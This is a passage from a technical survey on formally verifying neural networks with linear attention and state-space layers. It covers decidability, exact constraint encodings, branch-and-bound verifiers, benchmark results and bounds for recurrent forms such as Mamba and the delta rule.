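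The network itself can also become more sensitive with depth. If a single token is one number x and its query, key and value all equal x, one layer without a residual connection computes x³ and two layers compute x⁹. An input between 0.9 and 1.1 gives an output between 0.73 and 1.33 after one layer, and between 0.39 and 2.36 after two. Even a perfect verifier would report these ranges, because the growth comes from the network rather than from a relaxation.

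## Exact encodings and tests on existing verifiers

Verifiers compute loose bounds for multiplication and division, but both operations are algebraic, unlike the exponential. A finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities can therefore describe a linear attention layer exactly if it uses ReLU or polynomial features. Softmax attention has no such description, so this is linear attention's clearest advantage in principle.

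### Decidability

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". The algorithm always stops, and its answer is always correct. A verification problem becomes a statement of this kind ("there exists an allowed input with a margin of zero or less") once every operation in the network has a polynomial description. Linear layers already have one. The others are

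y = max(0, x): either x > 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0

y = N/D: y·D = N, with D > 0

r = √s: r² = s and r ≥ 0

Encoding the square root exactly makes it possible to encode RMSNorm, layer normalization and the scaling of keys to length 1. Trained weights can also be encoded exactly, because computers store them as rational numbers. Verification is therefore decidable for a transformer with ReLU feed-forward networks, any of these normalizations, and ReLU, identity or degree-two Taylor features.

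Tarski also asked whether the theory stays decidable when statements may contain the exponential function, and this question has been open since the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that the answer is yes if and only if verification is decidable for neural networks that may use ReLU, the sigmoid eˣ/(eˣ + 1), tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, ln(max(0, x) + 1).

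Half of their proof carries over to softmax attention. Isac and colleagues rewrite a sigmoid y as y·(eˣ + 1) = eˣ, and one can rewrite a normalized softmax weight a_j in the same way:

a_j · Σ_i exp(s_i) = exp(s_j)

A positive answer to Tarski's question would therefore make verifying softmax transformers decidable too. The other half of the proof turns an arbitrary statement about exponentials into a verification problem. For x between 0 and 1, it reconstructs ln x by adding the inverse sigmoid and the logarithmic ReLU and subtracting twice the inverse of tanh, then gets multiplication from ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. This construction needs all three smooth functions and does not cover softmax attention, so verifying softmax transformers could be decidable even if the answer to Tarski's question is no.

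Like softmax models, linear-attention models with exponentials in their feature maps, such as Hedgehog and the Performer, fall outside the scope of Tarski's theorem. A single smooth activation function in the feed-forward networks, as in GPT-2, also puts the whole network outside its scope.

### Margins of exactly zero

Even where the theorem applies, its benefit is limited. Suppose a softmax transformer's smallest margin over a closed box is 0.001. Interval bounds tighten as a box shrinks, so a verifier that keeps splitting the box and computes exponentials to enough digits will eventually prove a positive lower bound on every part. If the smallest margin is −0.001, the margin is also negative in a small region around the worst input, and a fine enough search will find a point there. The search can run forever only if the smallest margin is exactly zero, which would be a coincidence in a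 trained network.

A user who accepts a small error doesn't need Tarski's theorem. Isac and colleagues cite a result for networks with Lipschitz-continuous activation functions, such as ReLU and sigmoid. Deciding whether such a network's output can reach a threshold, within some error tolerance, is NP-complete, as is exact verification of ReLU networks.

Decidability also does not bound running time. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, verifying a feed-forward network is a linear problem, but verifying linear attention is still a polynomial one. In a head with identity features, no normalizer and one varying token of 64 numbers, the margin can be a cubic polynomial in 64 variables. If its minimum lies inside the allowed region, all 64 partial derivatives are zero at that point. This gives 64 quadratic equations, which can have up to 2⁶⁴ complex solutions, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. With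 two layers, the margin can have degree 9, and the maximum number of solutions rises to 8⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

An exact method need not list all these solutions, but the problem is NP-hard for linear attention, as it is for the softmax heads that Ataei studied, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* gives this growth as the reason transformer verifiers mostly use relaxations.

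### A ReLU head as a list of constraints

A practical exact method writes the network as constraints and hands them to an optimization solver. For one output position of a ReLU linear-attention head, the query q, the keys k_j and the values v_j are linear functions of the tokens. Let a_m be the features of the query, let c_jm be those of key j, and take each value to be a single number. The constraints are

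a_m = max(0, q_m) and c_jm = max(0, k_jm)

w_j = Σ_m a_m·c_jm

D = Σ_j w_j

N = Σ_j w_j·v_j

y·D = N

Each ReLU becomes one binary variable and four linear inequalities, as in a feed-forward network. The solver then minimizes the margin, which depends on y, over all tokens in the allowed set. With two keys and two features, the head has six binary variables and seven products. Four of these multiply two features, two multiply a weight by a value, and one multiplies the output by the normalizer. A whole head with 20 tokens and 64 coordinates per query, key and value has 2,560 binary variables and 2,960 quadratic equations containing 52,480 products.

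The last equation is correct only if D is positive. If every weight is zero, as can happen with ReLU features, D and N are both zero and the equation holds for any y. The solver may then choose an output that violates the property and report a counterexample that the network never produces. Adding the constraint D ≥ 0.001 would prevent this but would also exclude some allowed inputs from the proof, so the verifier has to prove separately that D stays positive. If the implementation adds a constant δ to the normalizer, the verifier can encode y·(D + δ) = N instead, which always determines y.

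A solver for mixed-integer linear programs can't accept constraints that contain feature products. It can represent a product exactly if one factor is a binary variable. A ReLU is such a product, since max(0, x) = b·x when b is 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise. In a feature product, both factors vary continuously, so the solver can only approximate it with linear pieces.

### Spatial branch-and-bound

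Solvers that accept products of continuous variables use spatial branch-and-bound. They replace each product with a new variable p and bound it with the McCormick planes. Solving the relaxed problem gives a lower bound on the margin and a value for each variable. If p differs from the true product at those values, the solver splits the range of one factor, computes new planes for each part and solves again.

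Suppose a query feature x and a key feature 1 − x depend on the same token, with x between 0 and 1, and the margin is 0.3 − x(1 − x). The true minimum is 0.05, at x = 0.5. The McCormick planes replace the product x(1 − x) with a variable p that can be as large as the smaller of x and 1 − x. At x = 0.5, p can reach 0.5, although the true product is 0.25, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.2. The solver therefore splits the range at x = 0.5. For x between 0 and 0.5, the other factor lies between 0.5 and 1, and one of the new planes gives p ≤ 0.25. The other half gives the same limit. The margin is therefore at least 0.05 on both halves, which proves that it is always positive.

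When the solver splits x, it must also update the range of the second factor, 1 − x. If that range stayed between 0 and 1, p could still reach 1/3 on the lower half, and the margin bound would be about −0.03. One split was enough here because it fell exactly on the worst input, but the solver generally needs many more.

### The cost of exact products

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses quadratic constraints to verify transformers with sparsemax attention. Sparsemax turns each score s_j into the weight max(0, s_j − τ), where the threshold τ makes the weights sum to 1. In the earlier example with scores of 2 and 0, τ is 1 and the first key gets all the weight, compared with 88 per cent under softmax.

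This function is piecewise linear. Its encoding uses binary variables to sort the scores and count the keys with positive weight, and a quadratic constraint to divide by that count. The products of queries with keys and of weights with values remain, as they do in linear attention.

The network had only one layer, with two heads of four coordinates each. It used ten time steps of driving data, with 14 measurements per step, to predict whether a car was about to leave its lane. Liao and colleagues left out the division in layer normalization and let only the last time step vary, but the encoding still had roughly 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables.

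They used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to search for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted direction. On five test inputs, this took an average of 2,367 seconds and 9.3 million search nodes, and the slowest run stopped at its one-hour time limit. Two techniques reduced the average to 223 seconds and about 495,000 nodes. One computes tighter ranges for the sparsemax weights, calculating each weight's minimum from its own lowest score and the highest scores of the other keys. The other searches outward from the original input in thin layers, because counterexamples tend to lie close to it.

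One linear-attention head of the size counted above would have about as many binary variables as this entire network and four times as many quadratic constraints. The encodings differ too much to predict a running time from these counts, but the sparsemax network was already close to the solver's limit. Liao and colleagues describe their networks as small-scale, with about 1,600 neurons.

When a verifier uses loose bounds, a low score can come from either a fragile network or a weak proof. Exact answers remove this ambiguity, so Liao and colleagues could compare the transformer with a feed-forward network of similar size. On 60 inputs, the transformer withstood larger changes than the feed-forward network in 26 cases, smaller ones in 32, and equal ones in two, although it was the more accurate network.

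Sparsemax removes the exponential and permits an exact encoding, yet its weights still depend on the scores and can concentrate on one key. On the lane data, it classified 98.3 per cent of cases correctly with one layer, against 98.0 per cent for softmax, and 98.5 per cent with two layers, against 98.6 per cent for softmax. The task is easy, so these results are weak evidence about language models. But someone who wants an exact encoding and doesn't need the reduced computation of linear attention has no obvious reason to prefer it to sparsemax.

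### Splitting in current verifiers

Leading verifiers combine splitting with bound propagation instead of passing the whole network to a general solver. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to products, quotients, exponentials and other curved operations. Its method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2023 and 2024.

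GenBaB can split the range of any quantity that enters a nonlinear operation. In attention, splitting the range of one key feature tightens the bounds on its product with every query at once. GenBaB looks up each split point from values computed in advance to minimize the total gap between the upper and lower bounds on the two parts. It chooses which quantity to split by estimating the margin that each candidate split would produce. During the first pass through the network, it saves linear bounds that express every candidate in terms of the input, and it uses these to estimate the margins without repeating the full calculation.

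Shi, Jin and colleagues tested GenBaB on small vision transformers with softmax attention, trained to resist attacks on colour images. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its range, and each proof had a time limit of 300 seconds. They discarded images that plain CROWN could verify and images for which an attack succeeded. The table shows how many of the remaining images α,β-CROWN verified.

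| Layers and heads | Images | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting all operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

GenBaB proved 73 to 90 per cent of these harder cases with the softmax in place. Nearly all of the improvement came from splitting ReLUs in the feed-forward networks. Also splitting the exponentials, products and quotients proved only one or two more images per model. Linear attention would keep those ReLUs, so replacing the softmax would not remove the main source of difficulty in these networks. Attention may still be responsible for some of the 7 to 20 images per model that GenBaB did not prove.

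Splitting helped GenBaB much more on some networks without ReLUs than on others. For a feed-forward network with sine activations, it raised the number of proofs from 4 to 60 out of 100, so GenBaB can make good use of splits on a curved function. The gain was much smaller for LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that combine sigmoid and tanh with products of varying quantities. On the colour images, proofs rose from 16 to 20 out of 100 for the smaller LSTM and from 9 to 14 for the larger one. The products may partly explain the smaller gains, and linear attention has them too.

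### Linear attention in VeriStress-GT

Troxell and colleagues tested linear attention directly with VeriStress-GT, a benchmark of 225 verification problems built to be robust, including 18 with linear attention and 17 with softmax attention. They ran five verifiers on a server with 32 CPU cores and allowed 600 seconds per problem. The table gives the number of proofs and the average time.

| Verifier | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
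|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 18 of 18, 95.6 s | 17 of 17, 137.8 s |
| NeuralSAT | 18 of 18, 69.7 s | 17 of 17, 140.1 s |
| PyRAT | not supported | 17 of 17, 6.1 s |
| Marabou | not supported | not supported |
| nnenum | not supported | not supported |

The two verifiers that handled both kinds of attention were faster on linear attention, NeuralSAT by a factor of two. However, these times can't be compared to tell which form is easier to verify, because the two sets of problems differ in input size and allowed perturbation. The linear-attention inputs have two to six tokens and ten classes, while the softmax inputs have up to 32 tokens and 50 classes. A head with 6 tokens compares 36 pairs of tokens, and one with 32 compares 1,024. But the allowed perturbations are larger for linear attention, at 0.02 to 0.08, than for softmax, at 0.0005 to 0.01.

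The problems are also easier than those from trained networks, because a fairly crude hand calculation can already prove the networks robust. In each linear-attention problem, every query gives one key at least ρ times as much weight as all the other keys together, so the output stays close to that key's value. Troxell and colleagues show that, at each position, the output moves by no more than

2·V/(1 + ρ) + (1 + 2/(1 + ρ))·ε·√d·‖W_V‖

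Here V is the largest distance between the value of a dominant key and any other value at the original input, ε is the size of the perturbation, d is the length of a token vector, and ‖W_V‖ is the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector. The classifier is then given a margin larger than this movement.

The bound is quite loose. When ε is zero, the output can't move at all, but the first term remains and equals a fifth of V for ρ = 9. The true margin is therefore often larger than the hand proof requires, so a verifier's own bounds can also be loose.

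The proof works for both ReLU and exponential features, and Troxell and colleagues don't name the feature map they used, so we can't tell from their results whether the verifiers benefited from an attention layer without exponentials. PyRAT supports softmax attention but not this linear form, which shows that existing software can be a more immediate obstacle than the mathematics. Other experiments on transformer verifiers, including those of Wei and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, Ataei, and Liao and colleagues, used softmax or sparsemax, so they provide no evidence about verifying a trained linear-attention model, and the 18 constructed problems provide very little.

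Because Troxell and colleagues knew the correct answers in advance, they could also catch verifiers' mistakes. Across the benchmark, Marabou reported five false counterexamples, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances, for instance when the perturbation was 99.9 per cent of the largest one the network could withstand. A separate test on networks that were not robust revealed a more serious bug. When a property could fail in several ways, one open-source verifier could keep only the last result and so certify a network that had a counterexample. The developers have since fixed the bug.

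These errors further limit the benefit of an exact encoding. In theory, its advantage over a search with a small tolerance is for margins at or extremely close to zero, where a solver that rounds numbers is least reliable.

### Polynomial networks

VeriStress-GT also contains networks without ReLUs or exponentials. These networks apply a linear layer, raise each output to the power d and apply another linear layer. Troxell and colleagues placed each input close to the decision boundary and varied one property of the network at a time. They used five inputs per setting and limited α,β-CROWN to 300 seconds.

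With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, the verifier proved all five cases at every even degree from 2 to 16, in about eight seconds each. One of the five cases timed out at degree 18, two at degree 20, and three at degree 22. The successful proofs at these degrees still took less than ten seconds on average. Increasing the inputs to 300 or the hidden units to 500 caused no timeouts.

The distance to the boundary mattered as much as the degree. At degree 10, a gap of 0.005 between the allowed region and the nearby boundary point gave five proofs out of five, a gap of 0.001 gave four, and a gap of 0.0001 gave one. For these networks, a numerical search from 50 starting points found no other part of the boundary inside the region. This is strong evidence but not a proof, so a timeout could in rare cases hide a real counterexample.

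If a verifier bounds each operation separately, the number of linear attention layers it can handle depends on how quickly the ranges of the multiplied factors widen with depth, not on the threshold of 18. The test networks apply a high power to one number at a time, and a verifier can bound such a curve fairly tightly with two lines. Linear attention without a normalizer and with identity features can reach degree 9 after two layers and degree 27 after three, so the threshold would put the limit at two layers. But this degree comes from multiplying different quantities layer after layer, so the verifier only has to bound products of two factors, never a 27th power.

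## Whether the recurrent form helps or hinders a verifier

The parallel and recurrent forms of linear attention compute the same output, but a verifier that passes bounds through them can get different results. The parallel form has a separate weight for every token, while the recurrent form adds all the tokens read so far into the state S and the vector z, so their individual contributions are no longer available.

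### One state for every later query

When each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the past affects a head's later outputs only through S and z. A verifier can therefore bound S and z once and use those bounds for every later query.

This saves most when inputs share a fixed beginning, such as a language model's system prompt, and an attacker controls only the text that follows. The fixed tokens' vectors depend only on one another, so they are constant in every layer, and so is the state after them. With 64 features and 64-dimensional values, the verifier multiplies each later query's features by 4,160 constants to get the fixed text's whole contribution to the numerator and the normalizer. These multiplications are linear in the features, so they need no relaxation.

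In softmax attention, a verifier can also store the fixed keys and values, but every new query needs a new exponential for each key. With 1,000 fixed tokens, that is 1,000 exponentials per query in every head. Linear attention has an advantage here, although the tokens after the fixed text still add the usual products of varying features.

### Insertions and deletions

Most transformer verifiers let the word vectors vary but keep the number of words fixed. Edits that change the length are easier to handle in a recurrent network, because its next state depends on the past only through the current state. ARC, a verifier for recurrent networks such as LSTMs, groups edited sentences that have reached the same position in the original sentence with the same number of edits of each kind, and keeps one set of possible states for each group.

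Suppose a sentence has 20 words, each with one synonym, and an attacker may duplicate up to two words and replace up to two others. The attacker can edit the sentence in 36,711 ways. At any position, however, the attacker has used zero, one or two edits of each kind. That gives nine combinations per position, so 180 sets of states are enough for the whole sentence.

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) extended ARC to softmax transformers. Its method, ARC-Tran, has to handle a softmax head that uses all earlier keys and values rather than a single state. Storing an interval for each earlier key would lose track of the number of edits. If the sentence is "A B" and the attacker may replace only one word, the interval for the first key must cover both A and its synonym, and the interval for the second must cover both B and its synonym.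 Together, the intervals also allow the sentence in which both words have changed.

ARC-Tran instead computes softmax attention one key at a time. For a given query, let s_i be the score of key i, g_i the logarithm of the normalizer after i keys, and f_i the head's output after i keys. The recurrence starts with g_1 = s_1 and f_1 = v_1 and continues with

g_i = ln(exp(g_(i−1)) + exp(s_i))

f_i = σ(s_i − g_(i−1))·v_i + σ(g_(i−1) − s_i)·f_(i−1)

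where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The two σ factors add up to 1, so each step takes a weighted average of the new value and the old output. In the first example of softmax attention, with scores of 1 and 2 and values of 10 and 0, f_1 is 10. The second step gives 0.73·0 + 0.27·10, or about 2.7, as before.

A deletion also shifts every later word to an earlier position, so the transformer adds a different position vector to each of those words' vectors. ARC-Tran keeps the word and position vectors separate and adds them only once it knows a word's new position.

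Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni tested the method on SST film reviews, using a transformer with one layer and two heads. An attacker could duplicate up to two words and replace up to two with synonyms. The table gives the percentages of test reviews that the network classified correctly, that ARC-Tran proved robust, and that a check of every edited version found robust.

| Training method | Accuracy | Proved robust | Actually robust |
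|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.9 | 9.1 | 63.3 |
| Random edits added | 80.5 | 9.0 | 67.3 |
| Adversarial edits added (HotFlip) | 79.8 | 14.2 | 71.2 |
| With ARC-Tran's bounds | 79.2 | 64.8 | 72.7 |

ARC-Tran produced all the proofs, so the increase in the last row comes from training the network to suit that verifier. On the normally trained network, ARC-Tran failed to prove most of the robust cases. The network also had no layer normalization, and the test included no deletions.

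ARC-Tran handles insertions and deletions starting from softmax attention, so this ability is not unique to linear attention. However, its recurrence must be rerun for each query, whereas linear attention uses the same state for all of them. Even so, a fixed-size state does not guarantee easier proofs. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni report that the LSTM from the earlier ARC work had higher accuracy than their transformer on unedited text but lower certified accuracy.

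### When the output stops being an average

In the parallel form, the same weights appear in the numerator and the normalizer, so a verifier can easily use the fact that a normalized head's output is an average of its values. Separate bounds on the recurrent states S and z don't capture that the numerator and normalizer share these weights.

Suppose two keys each have one feature between 1 and 3, both values are 1, and the query's feature is 1. The output is always 1, because S and z are the same sum. Interval arithmetic bounds each of them between 2 and 6, so it only guarantees that the output is between 1/3 and 3. The quotient of two weights had a similar problem earlier, but there the verifier could go back to the separate weights and apply the sorting method, whereas here it has only the totals S and z.

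ARC-Tran avoids the loss in this example by also writing its update as

f_i = f_(i−1) + σ(s_i − g_(i−1))·(v_i − f_(i−1))

If every value is 1, the last bracket is zero at each step and the output stays exactly 1.

A verifier for linear attention can recover part of the connection by tracking a relation between S and z as well as their intervals. If every feature is nonnegative and the value always lies between m and M, then for every feature r

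m·z_r ≤ S_r ≤ M·z_r

A new token adds φ_r(k) to z_r and φ_r(k)·v to S_r, so both inequalities stay true. They imply that the output for any later query lies between m and M. In the example, m and M are both 1, so the output is exactly 1.

But this relation recovers only the range of the values. In the earlier example, with values of 1, 0.5 and 0 and weights between 1 and 2, sorting gave a maximum output of 0.625. A verifier that tracks only the totals has S at most 3 and z at least 3, so its upper bound is 1, and the inequalities don't improve it. To get 0.625, it must return to the parallel form and handle one weight per token for each query.

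### Sums and gates over many steps

Each step of the recurrence carries the uncertainty of the old state into the new one. In a plain sum, if each write can vary by w, the bound on the state's variation is 100w after 100 tokens. The state can actually vary that much if the writes vary independently. The output need not become less certain, because the normalizer grows too. With 100 keys instead of two in the example above, S and z both lie between 100 and 300, and the output still ranges from 1/3 to 3. In a model without a normalizer, nothing offsets the growth in the state's uncertainty this way.

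A gate limits the growth. With a fixed gate of 0.9, the width follows the rule

width_t = 0.9·width_(t−1) + w

and never exceeds 10w. The oldest uncertainty fades away, along with the oldest information.

Most gates depend on the input, however, so a verifier has to bound them too. If the gate can be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95 and each write is exactly 1, the state eventually lies between 1/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.67 and 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. An uncertainty of about 6 per cent either way in the gate thus becomes a threefold range in the state. If the upper bound on the gate were 0.999, the state's upper limit would be 1,000, and if it were 1, the state could grow without limit.

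These ranges are exact if an attacker can choose the gate freely at each step. In a real model, the same token determines the gate, key and value, so a verifier that bounds them separately also allows combinations that no token can produce.

### Tying the gate to the write

Mamba is a widely used state-space model, a type of recurrent network whose state update is linear in the old state, much like gated linear attention. It links the gate to the size of the write. With a suitable choice of update formula, each number h in its state changes according to

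h_t = a_t·h_(t−1) + (1 − a_t)·c_t, where a_t = exp(−λΔ_t)

Here λ is a fixed positive number, and the network computes the timescale Δ_t and the target c_t from the input. The gate a_t lies between 0 and 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the target. If the initial state and all targets are at most M in absolute value, the state stays within that bound for sequences of any length.

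A verifier benefits from this only if it uses the fact that the two coefficients, a_t and 1 − a_t, sum to 1. Suppose the gate lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and every target is 1. A state that starts between 0 and 1 stays in that range and moves towards 1. But if the verifier bounds a_t and 1 − a_t separately, its bounds on the state converge to 0.05/0.15 = 1/3 and 0.15/0.05 = 3, the same overly wide range as for the quotient of S and z.

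Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, use the link to bound the effect of a changed input. They compare two runs from the same starting state whose timescales differ by a factor of at most e^ρ at each step and whose targets differ by at most η. If the starting state and the targets of the changed run stay within M, the two states never differ by more than

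η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

A change in the timescale can change the gate by at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a_t), so the change is small when a_t is close to 1 and the state forgets slowly. Each step replaces the old error with a weighted average of that error and a quantity no larger than the bound, so errors can't accumulate beyond it. With M = 1, equal targets and timescales within 1 per cent of each other, the states stay within 0.02 at any length. A numerical search for the worst case found gaps of up to about half the bound when ρ was this small.

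Mamba's released code writes to the state slightly differently, so for that code the bound also needs an upper limit on the timescale. The bound does not apply to Mamba-3, whose state update uses complex numbers.

Humphries and Midgley then built bounds for whole Mamba blocks in small models trained on one day of stock-market order data. Each block begins with layer normalization, whose outputs all lie in a bounded set, so they could compute M from the weights alone. An older kind of bound, which measures the change in the timescale by subtraction, grows with sequence length unless the timescale has a useful lower limit. With Mamba's standard timescale function, the older bound was about 20,000 times as large as theirs after 5,000 steps.

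Even the new bounds were 300,000 to 3.2 million times the largest effect that attacks found. The state update contributed to this looseness, but the gating and projection after it contributed more. Much of the looseness comes from covering every possible input at once. When Humphries and Midgley followed small perturbations around one input, their bound was at most 12.7 times what the attacks found. The attacks also suggest that the trained models don't become much more fragile with length, since going from 10 to 5,000 steps increased the largest effect by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3.

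### The delta rule

The delta rule, as Lindqvist and Orvieto write it, updates the state by

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and β_t sets the strength of the update. If the key has length 1 and β_t lies between 0 and 1, the matrix in brackets only shrinks the part of the old state along the key, so it never makes a vector longer.

Interval bounds can lose this property because they treat each coordinate separately. Suppose the key is (1, 1, 1)/√3 and β is 0.3. The matrix then has 0.9 on its diagonal and −0.1 everywhere else. If all three coordinates have intervals of the same width, interval arithmetic multiplies that width by the sum of the absolute values in a row, 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1. After 50 steps with the same key and β, the intervals are 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as wide.

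The true range grows far less than the intervals do. Multiplying the 50 matrices together before applying them to the original box shows that each coordinate's range is never more than 4/3 as wide as at the start. The intervals are exact after one step but then become too wide, because they ignore the dependence between coordinates that the first step created.

The problem gets worse with more dimensions. For a key with 64 equal entries and β = 1, the row sum is 1.97, so the intervals nearly double at every step. A gate of 0.9 would reduce the factor only to 1.77.

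If the keys and update strengths are fixed, linear bounds avoid the error because they keep each coordinate as a function of the original inputs. If the keys vary, the erasing term β_t k_t k_tᵀ S_(t−1) is a product of four varying quantities, which the verifier has to relax at every step. The verifier could instead bound the Euclidean length of the error, which the matrix never increases. This prevents the exponential growth, but each step can still add new error because the key varies, so without a gate the bound may grow with input length.

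Designers can also train a network to suit interval bounds. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studied a simple linear recurrent classifier with a fixed state matrix A. If the absolute values in each row of A sum to less than 1, the intervals approach a finite width instead of growing as the text gets longer. Penalising larger row sums during training raised the certified share of a set of toxic comments from 41 to 59 per cent.

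Thapliyal's dividing line between classifiers that a verifier can and cannot certify, a row sum of 1, is too strict. The delta-rule matrix has a row sum of 1.1, but repeated multiplication by it never increases a vector's length. If a classifier's matrices are fixed, a verifier can also write the final output as a linear function of all the inputs and compute its exact range, whatever the row sums are.

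### Unrolling and invariants

One of the two main approaches to verifying older recurrent networks, according to Humphries and Midgley, passes a set of inputs through a fixed number of steps, often by unrolling the network into a feed-forward network with one copy of the update per step. The verifiers POPQORN and Prover both work with a fixed number of steps. Because the number is fixed, a proof for 100 tokens does not cover a sequence of 101.

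The other approach is to search for an invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state and that no allowed token can lead out of. Every state in the set must also give an acceptable output. A verifier then needs to check only one step to prove the property for inputs of any length. Jacoby and colleagues (2020) used invariants for recurrent networks with nonlinear activations, as Thapliyal notes. Some methods test candidate invariants with the verifier Marabou. The proof succeeds only if the search finds a suitable set, but a failed search does not mean the network is unsafe.

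For the gated sum with writes of exactly 1 and gates of at most 0.95, the range from 0 to 20 is an invariant. The state starts at 0, and from any state in that range, the next state is at most 0.95·20 + 1 = 20. A plain sum has no bounded invariant if the attacker can keep repeating a token that writes 1, because the state eventually passes any limit.

An invariant need not be bounded. The inequalities m·z_r ≤ S_r ≤ M·z_r hold after any number of tokens, however large S and z become, and still hold if a gate multiplies both by the same nonnegative number. On their own, they prove that the output stays within the range of the values, which is also true of softmax attention. They don't help with the many recent models that have no normalizer.

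The delta rule does not guarantee a bounded state either. For a single value coordinate, the state is one vector s. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, its squared length changes according to

‖s_t‖² = ‖s_(t−1)‖² − (k_t·s_(t−1))² + v_t²

If an attacker can always choose a key at right angles to s and a value of 1, each write adds 1 to the squared length. The length is 10 after 100 tokens and 100 after 10,000. A gate of 0.9 would multiply the old squared length by 0.81 before each write adds 1, so the length would never exceed about 2.3. An effective gate is therefore more useful to a verifier than the delta rule alone, although forgetting old information is part of what makes recall difficult.

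### What Mamba's Lyapunov result proves

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove a stability result for inputs of unlimited length. They use the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which a small difference between two states grows or shrinks:

lim (1/T)·ln ‖∏_t ∂h_t/∂h_(t−1)‖ as T → ∞

A positive exponent means exponential growth. In Mamba, each derivative is a diagonal matrix of gates, none greater than 1, so the product of these derivatives can't grow and the exponent is at most zero.

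This shows that a small difference in the starting state does not grow exponentially if the timescales and other input-dependent quantities stay the same. An attacker who changes a token also changes those quantities. Humphries and Midgley point out that the derivative from one state to the next leaves out this effect, which their own bound had to control.

An exponent of zero is also a weak guarantee. Plain linear attention adds each write to the old state, so the derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is the identity matrix and the exponent is zero. Yet if every token can vary, the error in the state can grow in proportion to sequence length. The result also covers only one layer and gives no explicit constant from which a verifier could compute a margin.

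Halloran and colleagues studied rounding errors rather than attacks. They compared accuracy on a multiple-choice test at full and reduced numerical precision. With one reduced format, Mamba's accuracy changed by an average of 0.10 percentage points and that of comparable softmax transformers by 0.13. With another, the changes were 0.48 and 0.41 points. Mamba was therefore about as stable as the transformers when run at reduced precision, and more stable when the models were also trained that way.

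Proving stronger guarantees requires stronger assumptions. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) gives conditions under which a continuous-time state-space model is input-to-state stable, meaning that bounded inputs keep the state bounded and the effect of the starting state fades over time. The paper calls these conditions strong because the model's own dynamics must overcome any disturbance from the input.

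### The complexity of unlimited length

The earlier decidability result for linear attention with algebraic operations assumed a fixed number of tokens. Without that limit, even simple linear recurrences can make verification undecidable. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, ask whether any input sequence makes a given model produce an accepting output. A verifier that could always find an input that triggers a forbidden output, or prove that none exists, would answer this question.

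Their proof uses a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. Alsmann and Lange build a three-layer state-space model that reads a proposed list of the machine's steps and accepts only a valid run that halts:

1. The first layer adds up the increases and decreases to compute both counters.
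2. The second uses the update h_t = h_(t−1)/4 + x_t to recover the machine's previous state, and a small ReLU network checks each step.
3. The third adds up the errors, so that one invalid step is enough for the model to reject the whole list.

The construction contains no exponentials, no division by a varying quantity and no input-dependent gates. It also works for linear attention without a normalizer, because a head with a constant query and a constant key adds up its values, and a fixed gate of 1/4 gives the second layer's update. The problem stays undecidable even if the bits per number grow only logarithmically with input length.

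Two restrictions make the problem decidable. If the input can have at most n tokens, and n is written in unary, deciding whether the model accepts any input is NP-complete. The hardness proof needs only one layer with a plain sum. Each token adds one column of a matrix to the state, and a ReLU network checks whether the total equals a given vector. Deciding whether any choice of columns has that total is a known NP-complete problem.

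The other restriction is to use a fixed number of bits for each number, as real computers do. The model then has a finite number of states. If it reaches the same state twice while reading an input, deleting the tokens in between does not change the result. The length of the shortest accepted input is therefore at most exponential in the size of the model. With input-dependent gates and a constant precision of at least six bits, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that can be solved with polynomial memory, including all those in NP.

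For a linear-attention head with 64 features and values of 64 numbers, the state S contains 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible settings, which is too many to enumerate. Verification isn't easy with softmax attention either. Alsmann and Lange report that Sälzer and colleagues found similar complexity for transformer encoders.

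## Why a fixed-size memory loses associations

The fourth premise is that a model with linear attention stays good enough to be worth verifying. The main weakness of such a model is associative recall. In the sequence "A 2 B 8 C 4 B", each letter is a key and the digit after it is its value. The last B is a cue to recall its value, so the correct next token is 8. A language model has a similar task when a contract mentions a company again and the model has to supply the address that appeared forty pages earlier.

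When the cue arrives, a softmax head still has the key and value of every token, whereas a linear head has added them all into its state S. That state may hold too little information to distinguish one sequence of earlier tokens from another. Even if it holds enough, the head's attention weights may be spread too evenly to pick out the right key-value pair.

### The storage bound

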